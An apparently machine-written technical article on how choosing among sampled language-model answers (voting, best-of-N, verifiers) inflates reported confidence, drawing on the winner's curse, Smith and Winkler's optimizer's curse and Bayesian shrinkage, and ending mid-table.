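# The winner's curse in a language model's confidence after it chooses among sampled answers

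## How a model chooses among sampled answers and reports a confidence

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a weighted list of possibilities. Two runs on the same question may therefore give different answers. Developers take advantage of this by running the model many times and keeping one answer, which is usually more accurate than the answer from a single run. Many systems then report a probability that the answer is correct, such as 90%. People and programs use that probability to decide whether to act on the answer, pass the question to a larger model, or have someone check it.

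A rule that keeps the highest-scoring of several sampled answers favours answers whose scores are high partly by luck. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to exceed the true value of what it estimates, which statisticians call the winner's curse. How much this inflates a language model's reported confidence depends on the rule that picks the answer and on where the confidence figure comes from.

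### One question, ten answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, illustrate a simple version of the procedure with a school arithmetic problem about a woman who sells her spare eggs. She has nine eggs left after using some and sells them for $2 each, so the correct answer is $18. Suppose a model works through the problem ten times, writing out its reasoning each time, and gets $18 seven times, $26 twice and $14 once. These ten answers are the *candidates*, and N is the number of candidates. A *selector* is the rule that picks one candidate. If the selector is a majority vote, it picks $18.

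The system returns $18 and has to report a confidence with it. Seven of the ten sampled answers were $18, which suggests 70%. A second model that has checked the winning solution might give 94%, and the first model might write 99% if a user asks how sure it is. The procedure doesn't guarantee that any of these numbers is the probability that $18 is correct.

Wang and colleagues tested voting on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The 56.5% came from a single answer, built by choosing the most likely token at each step. The much smaller UL2-20B gained far less, going from 4.1% to 7.3%.

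Companies now sell this kind of extra computation. In August 2025 OpenAI added gpt-5-thinking-pro to ChatGPT, a setting that runs the GPT-5 reasoning model with parallel computation at the time of answering. GPT-5.5 Pro is likewise GPT-5.5 with a parallel setting switched on (OpenAI, 2026). Google's Deep Think mode explores several hypotheses at once, according to Doshi's *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (2025). A newer version, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, dates from February 2026. Parallel reasoning is broader than picking one of N candidates, since a system may also merge its attempts. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) presents a clearer example of scoring many candidates, a prototype that generates and scores thousands of variations of a program in parallel.

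### How selectors pick

Majority voting, which Wang and colleagues named self-consistency, needs no second model or training, but it does need answers that a program can compare. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) point out in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* that two correct programs rarely match character for character, so on a coding task every candidate gets one vote and voting is no better than taking a single sample.

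A *reranker* scores every candidate answer and sorts them by score. Keeping the top one is called *best-of-N*. The score can come from the model's own token probabilities. Kang and colleagues propose self-certainty, which measures how far the model's distribution over possible next tokens is from uniform, averaged over the whole answer, so a sharply peaked distribution scores high. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the first usable answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 49.1% of the time. The most self-certain of 64 candidates was right 56.7% of the time, and a plain vote over 64 candidates was right 63.4% of the time.

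The score can also come from outside the model that generated the answers. A *verifier* is a model or program that judges whether a candidate is correct, giving either a score or a pass/fail result. A reward model is similar, but developers train it to rate the quality of answers, and its output need not be a probability. Some systems prompt another language model to judge the candidates.

Systems that generate code usually choose among sampled programs with pass/fail tests. They run each program against a test suite, discard those that fail and submit one that passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses the version that picks at random from the passing programs and returns nothing if none pass. A test suite can pass an incorrect program or reject a correct one.

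The choice of selector can change accuracy considerably, even when the candidates stay the same. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) compares selectors on causal reasoning questions, using eight candidates per problem from one 7-billion-parameter model. Taking the first candidate gave 27.5% accuracy, and taking the most common answer gave 33.2%. Selecting with CALVER, a symbolic checker that tests each candidate's causal reasoning, gave 46.0%.

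A selector can return a correct answer only if one was sampled. Iyengar splits success into two factors, the probability that a correct candidate exists and the probability that the selector picks it if it does. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the first factor rises to 98% with enough samples, but the accuracy of majority voting levels off near 43%, so voting misses the correct answer on most of the problems where sampling found one.

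### Where the number comes from

The *stated confidence* is the number the system reports as the probability that its answer is correct. It may be the number the selector used to choose the answer, or it may come from another source. For example, a system can choose by vote and then report a verifier's score.

*Vote share* is the fraction of samples that gave the winning answer, which was 70% in the egg problem. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* that the shares of all the answers add up to one, so they have the form of a probability distribution whether or not they match how often each answer is correct.

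A verifier can produce a probability more directly. The decision models that Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, describe read a question with lettered options and compute one raw score, a logit, for each option. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(option k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

When a model chooses between "correct" and "incorrect" for a candidate answer, the probability of "correct" can serve as its stated confidence. Raising the temperature T flattens the probabilities, and lowering it sharpens them. Developers can set T on held-out data so that the probabilities match observed accuracy.

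Token probabilities are awkward to use as a measure of confidence in an answer. In a solution 200 tokens long with an average log-probability of −0.1 per token, a typical token has a probability of about 90%, and the whole text has a probability of about two in a billion. Neither figure is the probability that the answer, $18, is right. The average also varies little across candidates. When Wang and colleagues used it to weight each vote on GSM8K, accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 74.4% without weights, because their model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. Self-certainty separates right from wrong solutions better, but it isn't on a scale from 0 to 1. Kang and colleagues tested it for picking answers, which doesn't require such a scale.

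Lastly, the model can write its confidence as a percentage. The wording and timing of the request affect the number it gives. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports an average confidence of 87% when models gave it after answering and 91% when they gave it with the answer.

### Calibration, and why good ranking does not supply it

A system is *calibrated* if its numbers come true at the stated rate: of the answers it returns with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Two measures of failure recur in this field. The *confidence gap* is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, so a positive gap means overconfidence. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these with weights for the number of answers:

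ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model returns ten answers, each to a different question, with 90% confidence in five and 50% in the other five. Three answers in each group are correct. Mean confidence is 70% and accuracy is 60%, so the gap is +10 points. Confidence is 30 points too high in the first group and 10 points too low in the second. These errors partly cancel in the gap, but the ECE averages their sizes and is 20 points.

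Published results show both patterns. Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, tested models on 22 multiple-choice datasets and found that Gemma, an open-weight Google model, averaged 93.6% confidence at 72.8% accuracy. The ECE equals the gap of 20.8 points, as happens when a model is overconfident at nearly every confidence level. In the chemistry results, by contrast, written confidence averaged 87% at 83% accuracy, a gap of only 4 points, yet the ECE was 13.9. Gemma's overconfidence was present in single answers, so selection did not cause it, and any estimate of selection's effect has to subtract it first.

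A scorer's ability to choose the right answer is separate from its calibration. Suppose six of ten answers are correct. A scorer that gives every answer 60% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help choose among them. A scorer that gives the six correct answers 99% and the four wrong ones 95% ranks them perfectly, but has a confidence gap of 37.4 points. Adjusting the temperature in the formula above can shrink such a gap without changing which option comes first, because it preserves the order of the probabilities. A selector uses only that order, so high selection accuracy is not evidence that the winning score is a calibrated probability.

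In practice, models with low calibration errors can still differ widely in how many of their answers a user can accept. Zhuang and colleagues measured calibration errors of 3.7, 2.2 and 1.6 points for their models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. A user who wanted at most 5% errors could accept about half of the answers from the two larger models but only 2% from the smallest, because too many of its very confident answers were wrong.

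A score can seem to separate correct answers from wrong ones well across a whole benchmark partly because it is higher on easy tasks. That doesn't help a selector, which compares candidates for one question at a time. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, Iyengar found that a correct candidate outscored a wrong one with probability 0.79 when the two could come from different tasks, and 0.75 when they came from the same task, as they do for a selector.

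### How often a model gives an answer, and how often it is right

Vote share measures how often the model gives an answer. If the model answers the egg problem ten thousand times, the share of $18 answers will settle near some fixed figure, say 68%. But among all questions where the winning answer gets about 68% of the votes, the proportion of correct winners could be 50% or 95%. More sampling makes the estimate of vote share more precise, but it doesn't reveal that proportion.

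A vote share can also understate how likely the winning answer is to be right. Suppose eleven independent voters face a two-way question and each is right 70% of the time. The winning side takes about 71% of the votes on average, but it is right about 92% of the time. Singer and colleagues found this underconfidence across 39 datasets with human annotators. On a task of judging whether one text follows from another, the ECE of the vote was 16.9 points for human annotators but 1.5 points for eleven language models, probably because different models share mistakes, which lowers the majority's accuracy towards its vote share.

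Repeated samples from one model tend to share mistakes, so a common misreading of a question can win a majority vote. *Countdown* is a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) covers 3,483 such puzzles for which 32 samples included at least one correct and one incorrect solution. Majority voting chose a wrong answer on 24.7% of them, and a verifier reduced that to 3.1%.

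Judges, like samples, can agree on a wrong answer. In Iyengar's data, about a third of the wrong answers to problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

### When selection counts as inflating confidence

A higher number after selection is not by itself a fault, since the answer is usually better too. What counts is the change in the confidence gap:

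inflation from selection = rise in mean stated confidence − rise in accuracy

Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time in one attempt, and about 43% by majority vote. If a verifier's confidence in the single answers averaged 35%, it would be overconfident by 8 points. If its confidence in the voted answers averaged 51%, the gap would still be 8 points, so selection would have added no overconfidence. An average of 60% would widen the gap to 17 points, 9 of them added by selection, while an average of 45% would narrow it to 2 points, even though the stated confidence had gone up.

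Accuracy does not always rise with more candidates. In the tests by Kang and colleagues on predicting the output of Python code, the first usable answer was right 42.9% of the time. The answer that one reward model scored highest was right 42.0% of the time with 8 candidates and 39.6% with 64. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) reports a similar pattern for several scoring signals, with accuracy peaking at a small number of candidates and then falling. Any increase in stated confidence while accuracy falls is entirely inflation.

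The formula describes averages, but a user sees one number at a time, so the comparison also has to be made at a fixed stated confidence. When Zhuang and colleagues took answers singly, 92% of those that a 9-billion-parameter verifier scored at 80–90% were right. When each answer was the best of 32, 78% of those scored in the same range were right.

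## Why the highest of several noisy scores is too high

The winner's curse first drew attention in the oil industry. In 1971 Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, engineers at Atlantic Richfield, published *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*, a paper on auctions of drilling rights. Thaler (1988) explains their idea with a parcel of land that is worth the same to every company. Each company has to estimate how much oil is in the ground. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win, and the highest estimate is usually too high. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later mathematical treatment, quotes the engineers' conclusion that a company's estimates can be right on average across all the tracts it bids on but too high for the tracts it wins.

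Suppose ten companies independently estimate the value of a tract worth $100 million. Each estimate is right on average, with bell-shaped errors and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of an error) of $20 million. The highest of the ten estimates will average about $131 million, even though no company tends to overestimate. The highest bid can exceed the true value even when the average bid falls below it. Thaler suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class of students, and expects this result.

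In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of one item, while a manager choosing among projects often relies on one analyst to estimate the value of many. The highest estimate is too high for the same reason in both cases. In *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (1984), Harrison and March used the term postdecision surprise for the difference between how a chosen option turns out and what the decision maker expected of it. James Smith and Robert Winkler adopted the term in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and proved that the surprise should be a disappointment on average. The manager's problem also arises in best-of-N selection, where a verifier scores sampled answers as the analyst scores projects.

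### Smith and Winkler's theorem

Smith and Winkler define an option's true value as what an analysis with unlimited time and money would find. In their example, a $50,000 consulting study estimates a value that might cost millions to calculate. Similarly, a program's pass rate on 20 tests estimates its true value, which is the pass rate it would have on every test someone could reasonably write for the task.

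Call the true values T and the estimates X. The argument has two premises:

1. Each estimate is unbiased. Given the true values, X is right on average for every option, including the best and the worst.
2. The decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints the paper's main examples and sets out the proof in one line. Let w be the option picked and b the option that is truly best, which may or may not be the same one. Then

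X_w − T_w ≥ X_w − T_b ≥ X_b − T_b

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than w. Averaged over the noise, the right-hand side is zero, because the true values alone determine which option is b, and b's estimate is unbiased. The left-hand side, which is the amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds its true value, therefore averages zero or more.

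The proof doesn't assume that errors are bell-shaped, independent or equally large. The chosen option's average error is exactly zero only if the procedure always picks an option that is truly best. Picking the option with the highest estimate may well be the best choice available, but that estimate tends to be too high as a forecast.

People who know the theory still make this mistake. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) collected 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the past decade of *Management Science*, the journal that published Smith and Winkler's article. All but two estimated a model from data and then used that model to predict how well a decision policy would do, a method that is open to the winner's curse.

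### The size of the overstatement

The theorem gives the direction of the error but not its size. Calculating the size requires a model of how much the candidates' true values differ and how noisy their scores are. The standard model uses normal (bell-shaped) distributions. The true values vary around their average with standard deviation s, and each score equals the true value plus independent noise with standard deviation e.

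The scores then have variance s² + e², and the part of it that reflects real differences is the *reliability*:

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

The calculation also uses κ, the average value of the highest of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its value is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for sixteen.

The overstatement follows in three steps. First, the winner's score is on average κ standard deviations above the mean score, or √(s² + e²)·κ points. Second, only part of a high score is real. Among candidates that score x points above average, the true value averages h²·x points above average, and the other (1 − h²)·x points are noise. This applies to the winner too, because the scores alone decide which candidate wins, and in this model the other candidates' scores carry no information about the winner's true value beyond what its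 own score gives. Third, subtracting the real part from the whole leaves

overstatement = (1 − h²) · √(s² + e²) · κ

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same expression for systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the best-scoring version. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, writes it in the equivalent form κ√(e²(1 − h²)). In the oil auction, all the bidders are valuing the same tract, so s = 0, the reliability is zero, and the formula reduces to e·κ. With e at $20 million and κ at 1.54, this gives the $31 million excess in the example above.

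Suppose a model has written sixteen programs for one task. Their true pass rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the noise from using a short test suite is also 10 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √200, or about 14.1 points, and the reliability is one half. The winner therefore scores about 14.1 × 1.77 = 25 points above average, but its true pass rate is about 12.5 points above average. If the average program passes half of all possible tests, the winner will appear to pass about 75% but really pass about 62.5%. Selection still does better than picking a program at random, but half of the apparent gain is noise.

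### More candidates and more noise

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. In the programming example it is 7.3 points with 4 candidates, 12.5 with 16, 17.7 with 100 and 22.9 with 1,000. A common shortcut replaces κ with √(2 ln N), which is accurate only for very large N. Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, when the right value is 1.03, so using it on a small batch makes the overstatement look considerably larger than it is.

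The true gain and the overstatement grow together because both are fixed fractions of the winner's apparent lead. So in this model, adding candidates never makes the returned answer worse. With real scorers it can. In Kang and colleagues' tests, a reward model chose worse answers from 64 candidates than from 8. Random noise of a fixed size can't cause that decline. The decline requires a range of high scores in which answers with higher scores tend to be worse, which could happen if the scorer gives very high scores to a rare kind of wrong answer.

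Noise inflates the highest score more than the number of candidates does. In the table, N is fixed at 16 and the true spread s at 10 points, and only the noise varies.

| Noise e (points) | Reliability h² | Winner's score above average | Winner's true value above average | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 17.7 | 17.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 19.7 | 15.8 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
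| 20 | 0.20 | 39.5 | 7.9 | 31.6 |

Doubling the noise from 10 to 20 points raises the winner's score by more than half but lowers its true value, so a higher winning score can mean a worse choice. The gap between the winner's score and its true value grows roughly with the square of the noise when the noise is small compared with the real differences between answers, and in proportion to the noise when the noise is much larger.

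Developers can usually reduce noise by scoring each candidate on more items. The error in a pass rate falls with the square root of the number of tests, so four times as many tests halve it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measures the overstatement when a developer tries up to 100 prompts on a small set of test questions and reports the winner's score. The overstatement shrank roughly with the square root of the number of questions. This is the rate expected under the normal model when the prompts are nearly equal in true accuracy and noise mostly determines which one wins.

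Larger real differences between the candidates reduce the overstatement, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ and noise of 1, and later corrected an error in the simulation (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The corrected average overstatement at Δ = 1 is 0.54, up from 0.22. At Δ = 2, it is 0.21, up from 0.05, even though one option is clearly better and the procedure picks it 92% of the time.

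When some candidates' scores are noisier than others, the noisier ones win too often. Arbuzov gives the example of ten bidders for the same item, one of whom knows its value exactly. That bidder makes the highest estimate only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Similarly, a verifier whose scores are noisier for long solutions than for short ones would, other things being equal, rank too many long solutions at the top.

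Hu and Tang tested how well the normal model describes language models by choosing the best of several rewritten instructions on one set of questions and scoring it again on another. Across nine settings, the share of the winner's lead that remained on the second set differed from the normal model's prediction by 0.06 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The normal model overstated reliability when a few rewrites were much worse than the rest, because those rewrites increased the measured spread without helping to separate the good candidates.

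### Errors that all candidates share

The scores of candidates for the same question often share part of their error. A verifier's error about the question may lower every answer's score. A test suite may be easier than real use, which raises every program's pass rate. In Smith and Winkler's example, a company compares several ways to develop an oil field, and one estimate of the oil in the ground affects the estimated value of every plan.

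In a simple example, two options have equal value, and each one's estimate is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. The higher estimate is therefore 10 points too high in three cases out of four and 10 points too low in the fourth, which averages out to 5 points too high. If the errors are always identical, picking the higher estimate makes no difference, and the average error is zero. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high, so the higher estimate is always 10 points too high.

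In the normal model, this means splitting the noise into an error shared by every candidate in the batch and a separate error for each candidate. The shared error changes every score by the same amount, so only the separate errors affect which candidate wins. Hu and Tang's version of the formula therefore uses only the separate errors, then adds the average shared error at the end.

If half of the noise variance in the sixteen-program example is shared, the total noise for each program is still 10 points, but the separate part falls to about 7.1. The winner's score is about 21.6 points above the batch's average score, and its true value is 14.4 points above the batch's true average. Selection therefore adds 7.2 points of overstatement instead of 12.5, and the chosen program is also better. An even split is plausible, since the separate part made up 44% to 60% of the noise variance in Hu and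 Tang's data on rewritten instructions.

The shared error, however, stays in the reported score at full size. If it averages zero across questions, it raises some winners' scores and lowers others. If the verifier rates every answer 8 points too high, the winner's score will be about 15 points too high on average, with 8 points coming from the verifier's bias and about 7 from selection.

Shared errors matter again when someone chooses among questions rather than among answers. A user who acts only on winning scores above 90% will tend to act on questions where the verifier scored every candidate too high. This can happen even with N = 1. Hu and Tang describe a single candidate whose true value is one standard deviation of noise below the acceptance threshold. Its score is unbiased, but it passes only when noise raises the score by at least one standard deviation. When it passes, its score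 is about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average.

Correlation also makes the raw number of candidates a poor guide to the size of the curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* gives two estimates showing that pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. A correction that treated all the prompts as independent lowered the winning score so far that it was less accurate than the uncorrected score.

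Whether correlated errors help depends on whether the candidates or the judges share them. An error that every candidate shares doesn't affect which one is chosen. But if several judges share a bias towards one candidate, averaging their scores won't remove it. In Arbuzov's model, twelve judges whose individual biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Such a bias towards a candidate counts as part of e, and asking the same judges again doesn't reduce it.

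### The Bayesian objection

Some statisticians would say that this worry about selection is unnecessary. Bayesian statistics starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing what the true values are likely to be before one sees any scores. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the scores to give a *posterior*, a distribution describing what to believe afterwards. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, discusses a 1994 argument by the statistician Philip Dawid. The posterior already reflects all the data, and the data determine which candidate won, so learning that a candidate won adds no information and its posterior needs no correction.

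In the normal model, if a candidate scores x points above average, the posterior mean of its true value is h²·x points above average, where h² is the reliability. This estimate doesn't depend on N, the number of candidates, although high scores are more common when there are more candidates. With a reliability of one half, a candidate that scores 25 points above average has an expected true value 12.5 points above average, whether it was the best of sixteen or the only one scored.

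Senn shows the same thing by simulation, with noise variance four times the variance of the true values. In each of 500 runs he drew ten treatments and picked one at random, and in another 500 he picked the one with the highest measurement. In theory, the expected true value should rise by 0.2 units for each one-unit rise in the measured value. In the simulation, it rose by 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners.

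This doesn't contradict Smith and Winkler's theorem, because a posterior mean doesn't satisfy the theorem's first premise. If a candidate's true value is 20 points above average, its raw score will also be 20 points above on average, but its posterior mean will be only about 10 above. Posterior means are therefore too low for the best candidates and too high for the worst. But among candidates with the same posterior mean, the average true value equals that posterior mean, and this average is what someone reading a reported score wants to know. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recounts that Smith and Winkler themselves recommend ranking options by posterior means, a form of shrinkage.

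The objection therefore holds for a correct posterior mean. It doesn't apply to a raw score, and it depends on two conditions that are hard to meet.

The prior has to be right, because errors in it do more harm after selection. Suppose a developer believes that the true pass rates of the sixteen programs have a standard deviation of 20 points, when it is really 10. With noise of 10 points, the developer will treat 80% of any program's lead over the average as real, instead of 50%. For programs picked at random, the errors cancel on average, because the estimates are too high for programs with above-average scores and too low for the others. But the winner is chosen for its high score, so its estimate is too high. If it scores 25 points above average, the developer will estimate that its true pass rate is 20 points above average, when the true lead of such winners averages 12.5. With 100 candidates,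 the error grows from 7.5 points to more than 10. In a comment on Senn's *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013), Dawid warned that choosing what to estimate after seeing the data can enormously increase the sensitivity of the answer to the prior. Senn adds that using a normal prior with a known mean and spread amounts to having already seen the true values of thousands of similar treatments. Few developers know that much about a verifier's scores on a new kind of task.

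The posterior must also use all the relevant information. Senn's example is a researcher who takes 200 measurements of one treatment, splits them at random into ten groups of 20, and reports the highest group average. The other nine groups contain measurements of the same treatment, so ignoring them is an error by any standard, including Bayesian ones. Reporting only the highest of ten verifier scores for one answer would be the same error.

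The problem is subtler when candidates come in groups, as answers to the same question do. In a second model, Senn supposes that each class of chemical compounds has its own unknown average, which the other compounds' results help to estimate. In one of his examples, a compound measures 3, and its measurement alone would give a posterior mean of 2. If 99 other compounds in the class average 1, and the compounds within a class are truly all alike, his formula gives a posterior mean of about 1.0, which means the compound's lead over the others was almost entirely noise.

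Writers disagree about how much of Dawid's argument survives this. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) reads Dawid, Senn and the later author Mandel as agreeing that the immunity to selection is an artifact of priors that treat the true values as independent. That seems slightly too strong. In Senn's second model, once the calculation includes all the scores, it still makes no difference whether a compound was the highest or just one of the hundred. The independence assumption is needed only to justify ignoring the other scores.

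A verifier that scores each answer without seeing the others can overestimate the best one, even if its estimates are right on average for single answers. Suppose questions differ in difficulty, so that the average true value of their answers varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. True values also vary between answers to the same question with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the scores have 10 points of noise. If a single sampled answer scores 25 points above the overall average, its true value is about 17 points above it, partly because a high score suggests an easy question. If the answer is the best of sixteen, 25 is the usual top score on a question of ordinary difficulty, and the true value is only about 13 points above average. A rule that converts each score into an estimate separately would give 17 in both cases, and fitting it on more single answers would not correct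 the error.

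## Whether a calibrated score stays calibrated after selection

Smith and Winkler's theorem covers scores that are right on average for each true value. A calibrated score, like a posterior mean, is instead right on average across the answers given that score, so the theorem doesn't show that it becomes too high after selection. Whether it does depends on what we can infer about the winner from the losing candidates' scores.

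### When picking the highest score does no harm

Suppose a verifier gives each candidate a score of 60% or 90%, with equal probability, and is calibrated at both. Suppose also that all the questions are equally hard, so that one candidate's score carries no information about another candidate. A single answer scores 75% on average and is correct 75% of the time. Among four candidates, at least one scores 90% about 94% of the time, so the average winning score rises to about 88%. The winners' accuracy also rises to about 88%, so selection adds no overconfidence.

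Dawid's argument applies here. The rivals' scores have no bearing on whether a candidate is correct, or as Senn puts it, there is "no possible leakage of information from one to the other". So 90% of the winners that score 90% are correct, the same fraction as among all candidates with that score.

Even a very noisy verifier can be calibrated. If it can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, all its scores must be close to the average accuracy for it to be calibrated, so its highest score won't be far above that average.

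Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, give the exact condition for any selector. They define a candidate's error as its outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not) minus its score. If the score is calibrated before selection, then

average error of selected candidates with score s = Cov(error, selected | s) / P(selected | s)

The score stays calibrated if and only if this covariance is zero at every score, meaning that among candidates with the same score, the selector favours neither correct nor incorrect ones. In their example, 1,000 candidates score 10% and 100 of them are correct. A selector with some extra information keeps 200, of which 40 are correct, so 20% of the selected candidates are correct although their score is still 10%.

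Somani and colleagues say that calibrated scores stay calibrated under any selection rule that uses only a candidate's own score, and they give fixed thresholds and keeping the top k scores as examples. This is true of fixed thresholds, but the top-k cut-off depends on the other candidates' scores, so keeping the top k preserves calibration only if those scores carry no information about the candidate. The distinction hardly matters in a large pool of unrelated items, where the cut-off barely moves, but it does matter for sixteen answers to one question.

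McMahan and Muralidharan (2012), researchers at Google, studied a similar condition for advertising. *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* analyses auctions that rank ads by predicted click rate multiplied by the advertiser's bid. It proves that predictions can be calibrated for the winning ads if neither the bid nor the search query adds information about the click rate beyond the prediction. They think this assumption is strong but realistic, since click prediction systems normally use the query already. A verifier also reads the question, so it could allow for the question's difficulty, though it may do so only partly.

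### Easy and hard questions

In the next example, half of the questions are easy and half are hard. On an easy question, each candidate answer has an 80% chance of a "high" score, and a high scorer is correct 95% of the time. On a hard question, each candidate has a 20% chance of a high score, and a high scorer is correct 45% of the time.

With one sample per question, 80% of the high scores come from easy questions. A high-scoring answer is therefore correct with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 85%. A verifier that reports 85% for every high score is calibrated.

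Now the system samples several candidates and keeps one with a high score if it can, choosing at random if there are several. Going from one candidate to four raises the chance of at least one high score more on a hard question, from 20% to 59%, than on an easy one, from 80% to 99.8%. Hard questions therefore account for 37% of the high-scoring winners, up from 20%.

| Candidates | Questions with a high scorer | Share of these that are easy | Accuracy of the high-scoring winner | Verifier's confidence |
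|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| 4 | 79% | 63% | 76% | 85% |
| 16 | 99% | 51% | 70% | 85% |

The confidence gap grows from zero to 9 points with four candidates and 15 points with sixteen. It stops growing there because nearly every question then has a high-scoring candidate, so the mix of questions with one can't get any harder. Sampling is still worthwhile, since the share of all questions that get a correct, high-scoring answer rises from 42.5% with one sample to 69% with sixteen.

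Selection hasn't made any individual answer worse, since a high-scoring answer to a hard question is correct 45% of the time however many candidates there are. The verifier's 85% was always 10 points too low for easy questions and 40 points too high for hard ones. These errors cancelled out in the original mix of questions, but selection changed the mix. People are similarly overconfident on difficult tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes regression to the mean, caused by a noisy relationship between confidence and accuracy, as the simplest explanation.

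While the score is overconfident for the answers returned, it is underconfident for the high-scoring answers discarded. Across all high-scoring answers, 85% are correct. With four candidates, 76% of the returned ones are correct, compared with 91% of the discarded ones, most of which are extra answers to easy questions.

### Why accuracy at a fixed score cannot rise

Zhuang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which they call Proposition 1. Let θ stand for how easy a question is, which the system can't observe directly. They treat the candidates for a question as independent draws, given θ, and make two assumptions:

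1. At any given score, answers to easier questions are at least as likely to be correct.
2. Easier questions tend to produce higher scores. More precisely, for any score s, the probability F(s | θ) that a candidate scores below s doesn't increase as questions get easier.

It follows that the accuracy of winners with a given score cannot rise as N grows.

The proof looks at the questions on which the best of N candidates scores exactly s. On each of them, one candidate scored s and the other N − 1 scored lower. Questions with easiness θ therefore have a weight in this group proportional to

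h(θ) × f(s | θ) × F(s | θ)^(N−1)

Here h(θ) is how common such questions are, and f(s | θ) is how often a single candidate scores s on them. Adding a candidate multiplies the weight by F(s | θ) again, because the new candidate must also score below s. By the second assumption, this factor is no larger for easier questions than for harder ones, so the group shifts towards harder questions or stays the same. By the first assumption, answers with score s are no more accurate on harder questions. The group's average accuracy therefore falls or stays the same.

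If the verifier is calibrated on single answers, accuracy at score s equals s when N is 1 and can't go above s when N is larger. This is a weak form of overconfidence, because the proposition allows accuracy to stay at s and doesn't estimate the size of any fall. Accuracy at s falls only if difficulty affects both how often candidates score above s and how often answers that score s are correct. Overall accuracy can still rise with N, because more winners have high scores.

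A finely graded score can be less well calibrated after selection than the high/low score in the example. As N grows, winners that score 85% come increasingly from the hardest questions, because on easier ones another candidate would have scored higher. Their accuracy can fall well below what it would be on the average mix of questions. Such winners also become rarer, because the best of many candidates usually scores above 85%.

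To check the first assumption, Zhuang and colleagues used the average score of the competing candidates to estimate how easy each question was. Among answers that their 9-billion-parameter verifier scored at 80–90%, 75.6% were correct when the rivals scored low, 93.4% when they scored in the middle range and 98.3% when they scored high. They describe this as consistent with the assumption but not proof of it, because rival scores are only a proxy for difficulty. The result is more direct evidence on the narrower question of whether picking the maximum is harmless, because it shows that the rivals' scores carried information about an answer that its own score left out.

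Error guarantees based on single answers can weaken for the same reason. *Certified by Abstention* tested score thresholds meant to cap the error rate among accepted solutions. Its naive version set each threshold on unselected solutions and applied it to best-of-N winners. For one scoring signal, this error rate rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the cap as N increased.

### Calibration given everything the selector used

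Proposition 4 of Zhuang and colleagues gives a condition under which stated confidence stays calibrated after selection. Let q be a candidate's stated confidence, and let T be all the information that decides whether the system returns it. The condition is that, for every combination of q and T, a fraction q of the candidates with those values is correct. The result holds for any selection rule based on q and T.

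The proof is by averaging over T. The returned answers with confidence q may have different values of T, but a fraction q of them is correct at each value, so a fraction q is correct overall.

In the easy/hard example with four candidates, the useful part of T is the number of high scorers.

| High scorers among the four | Share of questions | Accuracy of a high scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 48% |
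| 2 | 15% | 70% |
| 3 | 22% | 92% |
| 4 | 21% | 95% |

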